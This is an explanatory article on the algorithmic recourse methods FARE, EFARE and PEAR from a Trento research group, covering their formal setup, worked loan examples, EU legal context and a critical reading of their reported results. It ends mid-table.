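# Algorithmic recourse in the work of Andrea Passerini, Giovanni De Toni and Bruno Lepri

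## What is algorithmic recourse, and what do Passerini, De Toni and Lepri want from it?

Algorithmic recourse is advice on which changes would turn an unfavourable automated decision into a favourable one. Banks, employers and public bodies use statistical models to sort applicants, and rejected applicants usually cannot see how the model works. Research on recourse, a branch of machine learning that took shape around 2019, develops methods to compute what they could do next. Andrea Passerini, Giovanni De Toni and Bruno Lepri, computer scientists in Trento, Italy, have published such methods since 2022.

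A bank refuses a woman a loan because of the output of a *classifier*, the model that makes the decision. The bank could tell her the reason, for example that her income was too low for the sum she wanted. It could also give her a *counterfactual explanation*, a statement of how her data would have had to differ for the decision to change. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed this form of explanation in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2017), with the example of an applicant who earned £30,000 and would have got the loan at £45,000. Such a statement describes only the classifier, so the bank can make it without knowing how people come to earn £45,000.

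A *recourse plan* is an ordered sequence of actions for her to carry out, such as taking a vocational course and then a better-paid post. Ustun and colleagues moved the field in this direction in 2019 by attaching a cost to each change and ruling out impossible ones, such as becoming younger. But a list of changed values is still a poor guide to action, as Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020) showed with an example in *Algorithmic Recourse*. Their applicant earns $75,000 and has $25,000 in the bank, and the lender approves if salary plus five times the balance reaches $225,000. According to the nearest counterfactual explanations, she needs either a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000. If she saves 30% of her salary, though, a raise to $85,000 also adds $3,000 to her savings, which is enough for approval. The advice can also fail. If a farm team moves its rice paddy uphill because higher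 ground looks better for the predicted yield, the paddy will also be in colder air, and the prediction may not improve.

### The problem and a worked example

De Toni, Viappiani and colleagues (2022), in *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation*, set the problem up as follows. A *feature* is one item of a person's data that the classifier uses, such as income or education, and her features together make up her state, *s*. An *action* changes one feature, as in "raise your income by $100". A plan *I* (the papers say "intervention") is an ordered sequence of actions, and *I(s)* is the state she reaches after the last of them. Each action has a *cost*, a number that stands for the effort it demands of her in the state she is in by then. The cost of the plan, *C(I)*, is the sum. Writing *h* for the classifier, the task is:

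minimise *C(I)* over all plans *I*, subject to *h(I(s)) ≠ h(s)*

The goal is to find the plan that changes the decision with the least effort. The order of the actions matters because one action can make the next harder or easier. De Toni and his co-authors apply only part of the lesson from Karimi and colleagues. In their model, a degree makes a raise easier to obtain but does not by itself increase anyone's income.

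Researchers measure success mainly by *validity*, the share of people for whom the recommended plan changes the decision. This measures less than the name may suggest, because no one carries out the plan during the test. A program applies the plan's changes to the person's data, runs the classifier on the new data and records the result.

Someone also has to decide which actions a method can recommend. In the method that De Toni, Lepri and Passerini (2023) present in *Synthesizing explainable counterfactual policies for algorithmic recourse with program synthesis*, experts write the list in advance to keep out age, sex and other protected attributes. This leaves a good deal to judgement. For example, the list for one of their artificial datasets includes a change of marital status, with "widow/er" among the possible values.

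An example with invented numbers shows why the effort needed for each change matters so much. A bank approves a loan if the applicant's income in thousands plus 10 times her education level is at least 60. She has an income of 35 and is at education level 1, so her score is 45, which is 15 too low. Each extra thousand of income takes her 1 unit of effort. Going up one education level takes 8 units if her evenings are free, but 20 if she spends them caring for a sick parent.

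| Plan | New score | Cost if a level costs 8 | Cost if a level costs 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise income by 15 | 60 | 15 | 15 |
| Gain one level, raise income by 5 | 60 | 13 | 25 |
| Gain two levels | 65 | 16 | 40 |

She should study a little and earn a little more if she has free evenings, but raise only her income if she is a carer. The bank's file is the same in both cases, so it can't be used to tell the two women apart. A method that assumed the lower cost for everyone would give the carer a plan with a cost of 25 when one with a cost of 15 was available. De Toni and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a system advises a borrower to cut his monthly expenses but has no record of a recent illness that has left him with high medical bills.

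### What the three researchers are after

Passerini is at the University of Trento and Lepri at the Fondazione Bruno Kessler, a research institute in the same city. They supervised De Toni's doctoral thesis, which he completed in April 2025. According to the profile *Giovanni De Toni* from ELLIS, a European network for machine-learning research, the project began in October 2021 and started from the question of whether people are still in control when an automated system treats them unfairly.

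First, they want advice to come with reasons. De Toni and colleagues objected that existing methods could recommend a better degree without being able to explain why a degree and not a change of job. FARE, their method for generating plans, has a version called EFARE that attaches a readable rule to each step. They also want the person to help shape the advice. When De Toni and colleagues introduced PEAR, which learns how hard different changes are for a person by asking her to choose between plans, they wrote that people should be "first-class citizens in the recourse generation process". The table above illustrates the main argument for involving her, which is that someone has to ask her if the decisive fact is missing from her file.

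The remaining demand is that advice should lead to approval at the moment when the person has finished acting on it. A degree takes years, and prices, interest rates and the classifier itself may change in the meantime. De Toni, Teso and colleagues (2024) argue for this demand in *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse* and propose a method, T-SAR, designed to give advice that works at a stated later date. The demand is hard to dispute, since a plan that was valid when the bank issued it is of little use to someone who returns three years later and is refused again.

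### Changing oneself and challenging the decision

The thesis groups these demands under *contestability*, the ability of individuals to challenge, appeal or seek explanations for automated decisions, and presents personalised recourse as a way to put that ability into practice. This overstates what recourse does, because contesting a decision means saying it was wrong, while a person who follows a recourse plan accepts the rule, at least for practical purposes, and changes until the same rule produces a different decision.

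The formal problem treats both the classifier *h* and the recorded state *s* as fixed inputs, so a solver cannot return "your file contains an error" or "this rule is unfair" as an answer. Suppose the bank in the illustration had recorded the applicant's income as 35,000 a year when it was really 50,000. She already qualifies and needs a correction, but the solver's plan would have her find another 15,000 a year.

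Turning explanations into plans also makes them less useful for contesting a decision. Wachter and colleagues wanted counterfactual explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, and learn what to change for next time. For a woman contesting a rejection, one of the most useful explanations would be "had you been a man, the bank would have approved". Recourse methods leave such explanations out, with good reason, because she cannot act on them. But the better a method is at leaving out what she cannot change, the less evidence of discrimination its output will contain.

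Recourse counts as part of contestability under the thesis's broad definition, which includes seeking an explanation, and someone who is given a recourse plan has at least learned part of what the bank considers. Still, De Toni and colleagues describe the field as helping "unfairly treated users" to overturn outcomes, and if the treatment was unfair, it is odd to expect the person who suffered it to do the work of changing the outcome.

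Venkatasubramanian and Alfano (2020), in *The philosophical basis of algorithmic recourse*, value recourse highly but worry about who can carry it out. People make long-term plans in which each step depends on the one before. Someone may need a loan to buy a car, the car to get a job, and the job to support a family, so one refusal can upset the rest of the plan. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano take having recourse to mean knowing in general that one could get harmful decisions reversed, which is much more than reversing a single decision. But many people have few resources to spare. In a Federal Reserve survey that the paper cites, 46% of American adults could not meet a $400 emergency without borrowing or selling something. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano fear that disadvantaged people probably need recourse most often and have the "least bandwidth" in time, energy, money and connections to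 carry it out.

Budde, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) raise the same worry in *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* and add that advice based on general notions of what people can do may recast structural constraints as personal failings. Personalisation partly addresses this. In the illustration, the plan that suits the carer takes 10 fewer units than the one she would otherwise have got. But she still needs 15 units, while a woman with free evenings needs 13 to get the same loan from the same starting point. To close that gap, the bank would have to change its rule or let a loan officer make an exception, and the recourse problem allows neither because it treats the classifier as fixed.

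The opposite danger is that a plan is easy to follow but leaves the person no better qualified. De Toni and colleagues warn that malicious users could adapt their method to "hack" a fair system, but this kind of plan can arise without malice. Suppose a university's screening model favours applicants with many books at home. An applicant could get through by buying 1,000 books, and she would be no better prepared for her studies. The plan would still count as valid, because validity requires only that the decision changes. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano read the definition of recourse by Ustun and colleagues as excluding such cases, since it covers only features that are, or should be, relevant to the decision. As examples of what it excludes, they give an artificial smile in a scored video interview and a change of name to "Jared" to get past a CV filter. But relevance is a judgement about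 education or lending, and querying a black box, a classifier that cannot be inspected, does not help one make it.

### What European law requires

De Toni and colleagues write that feasible recourse has "become a legal necessity", and cite a handbook on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law. Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues (2020) were more careful in *A survey of algorithmic recourse*, writing only that people have argued this. The legal texts support less than either claim.

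Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions include decisions necessary for a contract and decisions to which the person has explicitly consented. In those two cases, the organisation must at least let her obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Neither article mentions advice on how to get a better decision next time.

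In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that Article 15 of the GDPR gives a person subject to an automated decision "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and of its result. Wachter and colleagues had argued in 2017 that the GDPR contained no binding right to an explanation. The case began when a mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The firm cited trade secrecy and told her little more than that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. The Court said that neither a mathematical formula nor a detailed account of every step would satisfy her right to an explanation. For profiling of this kind, it added, the Austrian court could find it sufficient to tell her the extent to which different data would have led to a different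 result.

That is very nearly a counterfactual explanation, so researchers in this field have some reason to welcome the judgment, but it is far from a recourse plan. A lender could tell the applicant in the illustration that an income of 50,000 would have got her the loan, and leave her to find out whether she can earn that much and how hard that would be. The explanation also has a different purpose. The Court of Justice of the European Union reasoned that she needs it chiefly to express her view and contest the decision, which a recourse plan does not help her do.

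Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also lets a person demand an explanation when a decision significantly and adversely affects them. The explanation must be clear and meaningful, and must cover the part an AI system played and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only to systems on the Act's Annex III list of high-risk uses, which includes credit scoring. The Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026, but an amendment that the EU adopted in July 2026 moved the date for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027, as the law firm Cuatrecasas reports in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Article 86 is in a section on remedies, in a different chapter from the obligations on high-risk systems, so one can argue that it has applied since August 2026. One can also argue that a right tied to high-risk systems can't apply until the rules for those systems do. Under either reading,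 the lender owes the applicant an explanation from December 2027.

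## How can one learned program advise many people and explain each step?

FARE, the Trento group's first recourse method, uses a single trained model to produce plans for everyone a classifier rejects. De Toni and colleagues posted it without a name in January 2022 and named it in the 2023 journal version. They argued that earlier methods were too slow to give immediate answers because they solved a new optimisation problem for each person. They also objected that those methods queried the classifier very many times and gave no reasons for their advice.

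### From sorting lists to giving advice

De Toni and colleagues treat recourse as a problem of *program synthesis*, the automatic writing of programs from a description of what they should achieve. Ramakrishnan, Lee and Albarghouthi (2019) had already done so in *Synthesizing Action Sequences for Modifying Model Decisions*, but their "program" was the plan itself, a list of instructions for one person to carry out. Their algorithm tries sequences of actions and computes the best amounts for each, such as how many dollars to save. It found plans for all 100 test cases from a loan dataset, but for only 62 of 100 from a mortgage dataset with a more complex classifier. Each round of the search took about 15 seconds. The method also requires information about how the classifier's output responds to tiny changes in the input, so it can't handle a black box.

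Ramakrishnan and colleagues suggested finding one policy that works for any input by using *reinforcement learning*, in which a system learns from rewards for successful attempts. FARE does this with a program that takes any applicant's data and produces a plan for her.

The method came from research on teaching neural networks to write algorithms. AlphaNPI, presented in *Learning Compositional Neural Programs with Recursive Tree Search and Planning* (2019), combines a neural network with a search through possible programs. In *Learning compositional programs with arguments and sampling* (2021), De Toni, Erculiani and Passerini extended it so that its functions could take arguments, and trained it to carry out Quicksort, a standard sorting algorithm, on lists of two to seven numbers. The extended version sorted every test list of five numbers, 66% of those with ten and 2% of those with 60.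 The original AlphaNPI sorted 10% of the lists of five and none of the longer ones.

Arguments are useful for recourse because "raise income" can be one function that takes the amount as its argument. FARE is simpler than its predecessors in that it learns only one program, called INTERVENE, which uses the basic actions directly. AlphaNPI, by contrast, builds programs out of smaller learned programs.

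### How FARE finds a plan

An action in FARE pairs a function with an argument. For example, (change_income, 500) adds 500 to the applicant's income. The experts' list of permitted changes is a library of functions, each with preconditions that a person's data must meet. A precondition might restrict the action "rent a car" to people aged 21 or over, an example from Ramakrishnan and colleagues.

The library for German Credit, a dataset of loan applicants, has functions for the applicant's savings, job and housing, and for the loan's amount, duration and purpose, plus a STOP function that ends the plan. Some of these functions can produce odd advice. Functions for numerical features only add to the current value, and all the listed amounts are positive, so FARE can recommend asking for a larger loan but not a smaller one. It can also change the loan's purpose from a holiday to education, or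 set the applicant's savings to "unknown". Unless a precondition forbids such steps, a valid plan could consist only of changing answers on the application form.

FARE first converts the applicant's data into yes/no features, so the ten features of German Credit become 44. A neural network with a memory of earlier steps then outputs a probability for each function and each argument, and estimates the reward she can still reach from her current state.

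An untrained network makes poor suggestions, so FARE uses *Monte Carlo tree search* to look ahead, as programs that play chess and Go do. The tree starts from her present state. Each branch is an action and leads to the state she would be in afterwards. The search follows branches, tries new actions and uses the results to revise its estimates for the earlier steps. The network's probabilities guide it, and at each state it selects the action with the highest value of

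*Q + U + L*

*Q* is the expected reward, *U* is a bonus for parts of the tree that the search has rarely visited, and *L* is a score that falls as the action's cost rises. The search produces better probabilities than the network supplied. When a plan succeeds, FARE stores the whole trace of states, actions and improved probabilities. It then trains the network on a sample of these traces to reproduce the improved probabilities and predict the reward, so the next search starts from better probabilities.

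The reward for a plan of *T* actions is

*r = λ^T* if the plan changes the decision, and 0 if it does not

where *λ* is a number between 0 and 1. If *λ* is 0.9, a one-step plan earns 0.9 and a two-step plan 0.81. The person's effort does not appear in this formula. It enters the search only through the third term:

*L = e^−(cost of the action + penalty for repeating a function)*

This gives effort a rather weak influence on the choice of plan. In the worked example of the bank loan, the best plan for the woman with free evenings combined study with a raise and cost 13, while a raise alone cost 15. But if the library offers the larger raise as a single action, the reward is higher for the raise alone, because it takes one step and the lower-cost plan takes two. *L* favours lower-cost actions, but how strongly depends on the units of cost. Actions that cost 1 and 2 score 0.37 and 0.14, a difference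 large enough to affect the search. Actions that cost 8 and 15 both score below 0.001, so the difference between them has almost no effect. De Toni and colleagues describe the result as the plan with minimal cost, but a limited search that rewards short plans can't guarantee that. When they later adapted FARE for PEAR, they included the cost in the reward.

The costs depend on a causal graph, a diagram in which an arrow from education to income means that a degree makes a raise easier. FARE shares this idea with its main competitor, CSCF, which Naumann and Ntoutsi introduced in *Consequence-aware Sequential Counterfactual Generation* (2021). In their example, someone wants a degree, a move to the United States and a job as a developer. Without the graph, these steps would cost the same in any order. With it, moving, then taking the job, then getting the degree costs 27.5. Getting the degree,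 then moving, then taking the job costs 22.5, because studying costs less outside the United States and both the degree and the move make the job easier to get.

De Toni and colleagues drew the graphs for their tests by hand, which they list as a limitation. The order of steps in FARE's advice therefore reflects what the researchers believe about degrees, jobs and salaries. They did not check this order against the experience of people who had made such changes.

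### From the network to readable rules

Nobody can read reasons off the weights of a neural network. EFARE therefore replaces the network and the search with a simpler program, which De Toni and colleagues build in four steps:

1. Run the trained FARE on a sample of people and collect the traces of successful plans. The tests used 250.
2. Draw a diagram with one node for each function, including STOP, and a starting node.
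3. Follow each trace through the diagram. At every node, store the person's data at that moment and the action that came next.
4. At each node, train a decision tree, a series of yes/no questions about the data, to predict the next action.

For a new applicant, EFARE begins at the starting node and runs her data through the tree there. It applies the predicted action to her data, then moves to the node for that action's function. It repeats this until a tree predicts STOP or the plan fails by reaching its maximum length. The answers in the tree that led to an action form the rule for that step, such as "income above 5,000 and education = bachelor".

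Suppose EFARE recommends a change of job and prints this rule. The rule is faithful to the program, since the program did select the step by checking those two conditions. The applicant learns from it that EFARE recommends this step to people with a bachelor's degree and an income above 5,000, but not why the bank refused her. The bank's classifier may not use education at all, and education may be in the rule only because the hand-drawn graph makes changing jobs easier for graduates. She may not even have a degree, because the rule for a later step describes her data as they would be after the earlier steps, and the plan may have started with getting a degree.

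The rule also doesn't answer the question De Toni and colleagues began with, why a degree rather than a change of job. To answer it, EFARE would have to show her that changing jobs would fail or take more effort. The tree search compares alternatives, but EFARE keeps only the actions that FARE selected. Some rules contain no reason. In De Toni and colleagues' published pseudocode, a node where all the sampled traces continued in the same way gets no decision tree, and its rule is "True".

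### How well it works

De Toni and colleagues tested the methods on 100 people from each of four datasets. Adult, the largest, consists of American census records, and its classifier predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. This prediction stands in for a real decision, since the people in the dataset were not applying for anything. On German Credit and Adult, a couple of actions are usually enough, so they also generated two artificial datasets that require longer plans and wrote the decision rules for them. The table gives the validity of each method.

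| Dataset | FARE | FARE's network without search | EFARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 100% | 0% | 94% |
| Adult | 93% | 0% | 66% |
| Artificial, shorter plans | 98% | 59% | 99% |
| Artificial, longer plans | 92% | 0% | 87% |

The network is nearly useless by itself, but it was trained only to guide a search. When De Toni and colleagues later trained a separate network by plain reinforcement learning, it reached 76% on Adult but only 12% on GiveMeSomeCredit, another loan dataset. FARE reached 90% and 86% in the same tests. Search is therefore not always necessary, but it makes the results much more reliable.

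EFARE loses little compared with FARE except on Adult, where validity drops from 93% to 66%. De Toni and colleagues attribute the drop to the number of traces. They used 250 for every dataset, although Adult has 125 yes/no features and German Credit only 44. This is plausible because validity on Adult rose when they sampled more traces, but the rules also became longer. With 250 traces, the rules already averaged 6.5 conditions on Adult, against about three on the other datasets, and De Toni and colleagues cite seven concepts as the most an explanation should contain. So for a complicated classifier, EFARE can help more people only by giving them reasons that are harder to follow. The tests counted conditions but did not ask anyone to read the rules, so how much harder is unknown.

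### The comparison with CSCF

CSCF is an evolutionary method. For each person, it creates a population of random plans, then repeatedly combines the best with others and adds new random ones. This took about 693 seconds per person in the tests. FARE took about as long to train, but only had to be trained once. After that, it produced each plan in less than a second and needed about a hundredth as many queries per person as CSCF. EFARE needed none.

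Speed and fewer queries matter less when a bank runs the method, because it can query its own classifier as often as it likes, and an applicant considering a two-year degree can wait twelve minutes for advice. They matter more to an outside organisation with limited access to the classifier, or to a system like PEAR, which has to generate new plans while the person waits.

FARE matched or exceeded CSCF's validity on all four datasets, with the clearest lead on the artificial ones. CSCF rarely found plans of more than two actions, while FARE found plans of up to five. The comparison put CSCF at some disadvantage, because De Toni and colleagues allowed it at most 200 candidate plans over 50 rounds. Naumann and Ntoutsi had run it with 500 over 150 rounds, more than seven times the work. A full run might have found more plans, though it would also have taken longer. CSCF also gives each person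 several plans to choose from, typically seven on Adult in Naumann and Ntoutsi's tests, while FARE gives one. Validity does not measure this advantage.

FARE's plans also had a higher average cost. De Toni and colleagues attribute this partly to FARE finding plans for harder cases, since each method's average covers only the people for whom it found a plan. The difference shrank substantially among people for whom every method found one. De Toni and colleagues published exact figures for the later tests, which used simulated personal costs that neither method had access to. "Low scorers" are rejected people whose classifier scores were in the lowest quarter.

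| Dataset | Method | Validity | Average cost | Validity, low scorers | Average cost, low scorers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | FARE | 90% | 286 | 71% | 439 |
| Adult | CSCF | 78% | 154 | 25% | 383 |
| GiveMeSomeCredit | FARE | 86% | 162 | 47% | 319 |
| GiveMeSomeCredit | CSCF | 57% | 101 | 13% | 191 |

To estimate roughly how much the harder cases explain, suppose that FARE's plans cost the same as CSCF's for as many people as CSCF could help. On Adult, the plans for the remaining 12% would then have to cost about 1,140 each to bring FARE's average up to 286, far more than the 439 that its plans cost for low scorers. Harder cases therefore probably explain only a small part of the gap on Adult. FARE seems to recommend plans with needlessly high costs to many people there, as one might expect when the reward depends on the number of steps and not on effort. On GiveMeSomeCredit, the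 same calculation gives about 280, less than the 319 for low scorers, so harder cases could explain the whole gap.

The best argument for FARE is its results for low scorers, the people furthest from approval. It found valid plans for about three times as many of them as CSCF did.

### Advice without access to the classifier

Once someone with access to the classifier has trained EFARE, an applicant could run it on her own computer without telling the bank that she was looking for advice. She could also see how the plan changed if she entered different data. De Toni and colleagues present this as a gain in usability. A lender may like it less, because anyone could run the program on thousands of invented applicants and work out roughly which ones the classifier would accept.

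The drawback is that EFARE doesn't check its plans with the classifier, so the applicant would know only that a decision tree had predicted STOP. In the tests, EFARE failed for 34 of the 100 people from the Adult dataset. She would notice a failure if the program reached the maximum length without stopping, but any other failed plan would look like a good one, with a rule attached to every step. The bank could catch these failures by running its classifier once on the final state of each plan before she starts. She would have to show the bank her plan, but the check would take almost no time.

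Even a plan that passes this check assumes that she will carry out every action exactly. *SafeAR* (2023) criticises another recourse method that uses reinforcement learning for treating the effects of actions as certain, and the objection also applies to FARE. When Ramakrishnan and colleagues varied the amounts in their own plans by up to 3%, only about half of the plans for Adult still succeeded at least 80% of the time. Plans for the two loan datasets were more robust. FARE's reward is the same whether a plan clears the threshold comfortably or barely, so its training does not favour plans that leave her a margin for error.

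## How can a system learn which changes are hard for a particular person?

PEAR learns how hard each change is for a person from her choices between plans. De Toni and colleagues developed it because FARE and its competitors treat a given change as equally hard for everyone.

They measure success by *regret*, the extra cost to a person of the recommended plan over the plan that would be best for her. If *w* stands for the weights that determine her true costs, *I* for the recommended plan and *I\** for the best one, then

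regret = *C(I | w) − C(I\* | w)*

In the loan example, the carer's regret is 25 − 15 = 10 if she gets the plan that suits the woman with free evenings. But if someone's best plan has a cost of 400 and she gets that plan, her regret is zero, however exhausting the plan is.

### Choices instead of numbers

Some earlier methods require people to put a number on the effort of every possible action, but De Toni and colleagues object that people can rarely do this. The carer may be sure that she would rather earn more than study, but she could hardly say whether a course is 8 or 20 times as hard as earning an extra thousand. Other methods compute a large collection of plans without regard to the person and let her pick one. She can properly compare only a few of them, and there may be none that suits her. PEAR can't learn from her past behaviour either, as a film recommendation system would, because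 most people apply for a loan only a few times in their lives.

Choosing between two plans is easier for her, but PEAR learns only which plan is less difficult for her, not how difficult either one is. It therefore needs a general formula for difficulty, so that it can learn something about all the other plans from her answer about two.

### The cost formula

In PEAR, changing feature *k* from *s_k* to *s_k′* costs

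*w_k · |s_k′ − s_k| + Σ w_jk · s_j*

The first term is her weight for that feature times the size of the change. The sum runs over the features *j* with an arrow to *k* in the causal graph, each of which makes the change harder or easier depending on its current value. A link that makes a change easier, such as the one from education to income, is negative.

Suppose a plan raises each of two features from 1 to 2. Their weights are 1 and 0.5, and the link from the first feature to the second is −0.2. Changing the first feature costs 1 in either order. If it is changed first, changing the second costs 0.5 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.1, because the first is already at 2, and the total is 1.1. If the second is changed first, that change costs 0.5 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.3, because the first is still at 1, and the total is 1.3.

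De Toni and colleagues give a practical reason for linking the costs of changes rather than the features themselves. Whether a degree would raise a person's income is a hard causal question, but they can ask the person whether a degree would make a raise easier to get. This is a little optimistic, since someone without a degree can only guess.

The formula is also crude. It assigns the same cost to the twentieth extra hour of work per week as to the first. A link also lowers the cost of a change by the same amount whatever the size of the change, so education takes as much off the cost of a $100 raise as off that of a $10,000 raise. In the illustration, she could raise the second feature in two half-steps after raising the first. The reduction would then apply twice, and the two half-steps would have a total cost of 2 × (0.25 − 0.4) = −0.3. De Toni and colleagues define costs as positive,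 but the formula does not ensure that they are.

### From one answer to the next question

PEAR starts with a *prior*, a probability distribution over possible weights that stands for what it assumes about people in general. De Toni and colleagues use a mixture of Gaussians, or bell curves, so that different curves can represent groups with different preferences. Each round then has four steps:

1. PEAR searches for plans that change the decision and selects two to four of them as the *choice set*.
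2. She picks the plan she prefers.
3. PEAR updates its distribution by Bayes' rule. Weights that made her pick likely gain probability, and the others lose it.
4. PEAR applies the first action of her chosen plan to her data, and the next round starts from there. If this already changes the decision, it goes back to her actual data.

After the last round, PEAR averages the updated weights, searches once more from the user's actual data and recommends the result. She can stop earlier if she likes one of the plans it offers.

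The fourth step lets PEAR learn about costs at later stages of a plan, but makes the questions harder to answer. For example, a woman without a degree may have to say what she would rather do next if she had one.

The update can allow for mistakes. In the noisy version, the probability that she picks plan *I* is proportional to *e^(−β·C(I | w))*, where a higher *β* means more consistent answers. Suppose PEAR assigns equal probability to two cases: plan A costs her 2 and plan B costs her 8, or the reverse. With *β* = 0.5, she picks the easier plan 95% of the time. If she picks A, the probability that A is easier rises from 50% to 95%.

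The search adapts FARE. Its reward now falls as the plan's expected cost to her rises, and it includes a bonus for plans that cost her less than the plan for an average person would. De Toni and colleagues add each person's estimated costs to the network's input, so one trained network can still serve everyone. For training, they drew random weights from the prior for each person in the data.

### Which plans to show

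In *On the Equivalence of Optimal Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Query Sets*, Viappiani and Boutilier (2020) proved that if people answer without mistakes, the best set of a given size to recommend from is also the best set to ask about, at least for a system that looks only one question ahead. Under those conditions, the system doesn't have to choose between showing her good plans and asking her an informative question.

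PEAR, which Viappiani co-authored, therefore scores each choice set by its *expected utility of selection*. If she answers without error, this is minus the expected cost of whichever plan in the set is easiest for her. The illustration now also includes a plan C, whose cost is always 4.

| Choice set | Lowest cost if A is easy | Lowest cost if B is easy | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| C alone | 4 | 4 | 4 |
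| A and C | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| A and B | 2 | 2 | 2 |

C is the best single recommendation, because A and B each have an average difficulty of 5. But the best choice set is A and B, because one of them is sure to suit her.

Comparing every possible set would take too long, so PEAR builds the set *greedily*. It takes the best single plan, then adds whichever plan improves the score most. Here it takes C first, adds A or B, and ends at an expected cost of 3. In this small example the question is just as informative, because if she prefers C to A, then A must have a cost of 8 for her and B a cost of 2. But she is choosing from a worse pair of plans, and in larger problems a set with a lower score can also be less informative.

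De Toni and colleagues cite a guarantee that the greedy set reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible score. The guarantee requires scores that are never negative, but theirs are the negative of the cost. In the example, 63% of the best score of −2 is −1.26, and the greedy set scores only −3. The guarantee holds if the score is instead a fixed ceiling, such as 10, minus the cost. The greedy set then scores 7 and the best set 8. However, the guaranteed minimum is only 5.06, which corresponds to an expected cost of 4.94, and C alone has a lower expected cost.

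PEAR selects its questions as if people made no mistakes, even in the noisy version. Viappiani and Boutilier showed that the resulting loss is limited. With two plans, mistakes can raise the expected cost by at most 0.28/*β*. For A and B with *β* = 0.5, the limit is 0.56, and the expected cost rises by about 0.3, from 2 to about 2.3.

### What the simulations found

De Toni and colleagues tested PEAR on 300 rejected people from each of two datasets, Adult and GiveMeSomeCredit. A program simulated each person's answers, using random hidden weights for that person to pick plans either without mistakes or with the noise described above. The table repeats the earlier figures for FARE and CSCF, which used only the average weights, and adds PEAR's validity and average cost after ten noisy answers. De Toni and colleagues call the people with low scores "hard" users.

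| Dataset | People | PEAR | FARE | CSCF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | All | 100%, cost 147 | 90%, cost 286 | 78%, cost 154 |
| Adult | Low scorers | 99%, cost 301 | 71%, cost 439 | 25%, cost 383 |
| GiveMeSomeCredit | All | 89%, cost 100 | 86%, cost 162 | 57%, cost 101 |
| GiveMeSomeCredit | Low scorers | 58%, cost 262 | 47%, cost 319 | 13%, cost 191 |

Each average cost again seems to cover only the people that method could help, so comparing the averages probably understates PEAR's advantage over CSCF. On GiveMeSomeCredit, the two methods have almost the same average cost, but PEAR helped over 50% more people.

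The comparison with FARE is harder to interpret because PEAR, unlike FARE, both asks questions and includes cost in the reward for its search. The new reward would probably have lowered FARE's costs even without questions. The search probably also explains most of the gain in validity, since knowing what a person finds hard doesn't change what the classifier accepts.

De Toni and colleagues rescaled regret so that 1 is the plan PEAR would recommend before asking anything and 0 is the plan it finds when it knows the person's true weights. After ten questions, regret ranged from 0.09 on Adult, with error-free answers and four plans per question, to 0.45 on GiveMeSomeCredit, with noisy answers and two plans per question. Even in the worst case, the questions removed more than half of the avoidable cost.

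De Toni and colleagues' results don't support their conclusion that PEAR's plans are "at least 50% cheaper" than plans that ignore preferences. If the plan before any questions costs 150 and the best one costs 100, a regret of 0.45 means a cost of 122.5, which is only 18% lower than 150. In the table, PEAR's plans cost 49% less than FARE's on Adult and 38% less on GiveMeSomeCredit, but only 5% and 0.5% less than CSCF's. They write "up to 50%" in the introduction, which is closer to these results.

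PEAR's lead also depends on the classifier. When De Toni and colleagues replaced the neural network that made the decisions with a decision tree, FARE did better than PEAR on the Adult dataset, with 94% validity at a cost of 142, compared with 88% at 168 for PEAR.

Removing every arrow from the hand-drawn causal graph raised PEAR's average cost only moderately, from 147 to 173 on Adult and from 100 to 107 on GiveMeSomeCredit. This test did not examine the effect of false arrows.

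A bigger problem is that the simulated people fit PEAR's assumptions. Their weights came from a mixture of six Gaussians, apparently the same one PEAR used as its prior. Their costs followed PEAR's formula, and their mistakes had the form that PEAR allows for. The results are good evidence that PEAR can recover the weights of people who behave as it assumes, but they don't show whether real people behave that way.

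De Toni and colleagues also built XPEAR, which adds rules like EFARE's to the plans so that people know more about their options. The average cost with XPEAR was 203 on Adult and 130 on GiveMeSomeCredit, about 39% and 29% higher than with PEAR. In these tests, then, the group's aim of giving reasons conflicted with its aim of making plans suit the person.

Kancheti, Vigneswaran and colleagues (2025), in *HARE*, object that PEAR assumes costs follow a graph and that it works only with FARE. Their method, HARE, has no cost formula and can start from the output of any recourse method. It asks people to compare end results, such as an income of 130 with a credit score of 26 against an income of 145 with a score of 21, and then looks for results similar to their favourite. This avoids a doubtful assumption about costs, but it leaves each person to work out how to reach the result and how hard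 that would be. Kancheti and colleagues also relied on simulated answers, and some of the simulated preferences were odd, such as a 54-year-old whose hidden ideal was to work two hours a week and make $17,184 in capital gains.

### Changes a person cannot make at all

PEAR treats every change on the experts' list as possible for everyone at some cost. Budde and colleagues object that a method of this kind can recommend changes that a particular person cannot make. Suppose the carer can't leave the house in the evenings, and both plans in her first choice set include an evening course. PEAR still requires her to pick one, and learns only that she prefers it to the other. More answers could raise her estimated weight for education, but a prior made of bell curves gives almost no probability to weights high enough to effectively rule a change out.

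Budde and colleagues distinguish *hard constraints*, the features a person cannot change, from *soft constraints*, how difficult she thinks the others are to change. They propose asking her about both before computing any plan. She would mark the features she cannot change, then rank the rest or give each a difficulty score. A ranking doesn't show how much harder one change is than another, so they suggest that the system could then ask questions like PEAR's.

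They then simulated how such constraints affect recourse. Their main dataset is a synthetic version of German Credit in which people can change their income, savings, and the loan's amount and duration. They call a result plausible if the person's new data are at least as likely, given the population, as her old data. One of their two methods is an exhaustive search that accepts only plausible results. The other, iCARMA, is a trained network that runs faster and favours plausible results but can return implausible ones.

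| Features a person can change | Validity, exhaustive search | Validity, iCARMA | Plausible results, iCARMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 95.9% | 99.9% | 88.6% |
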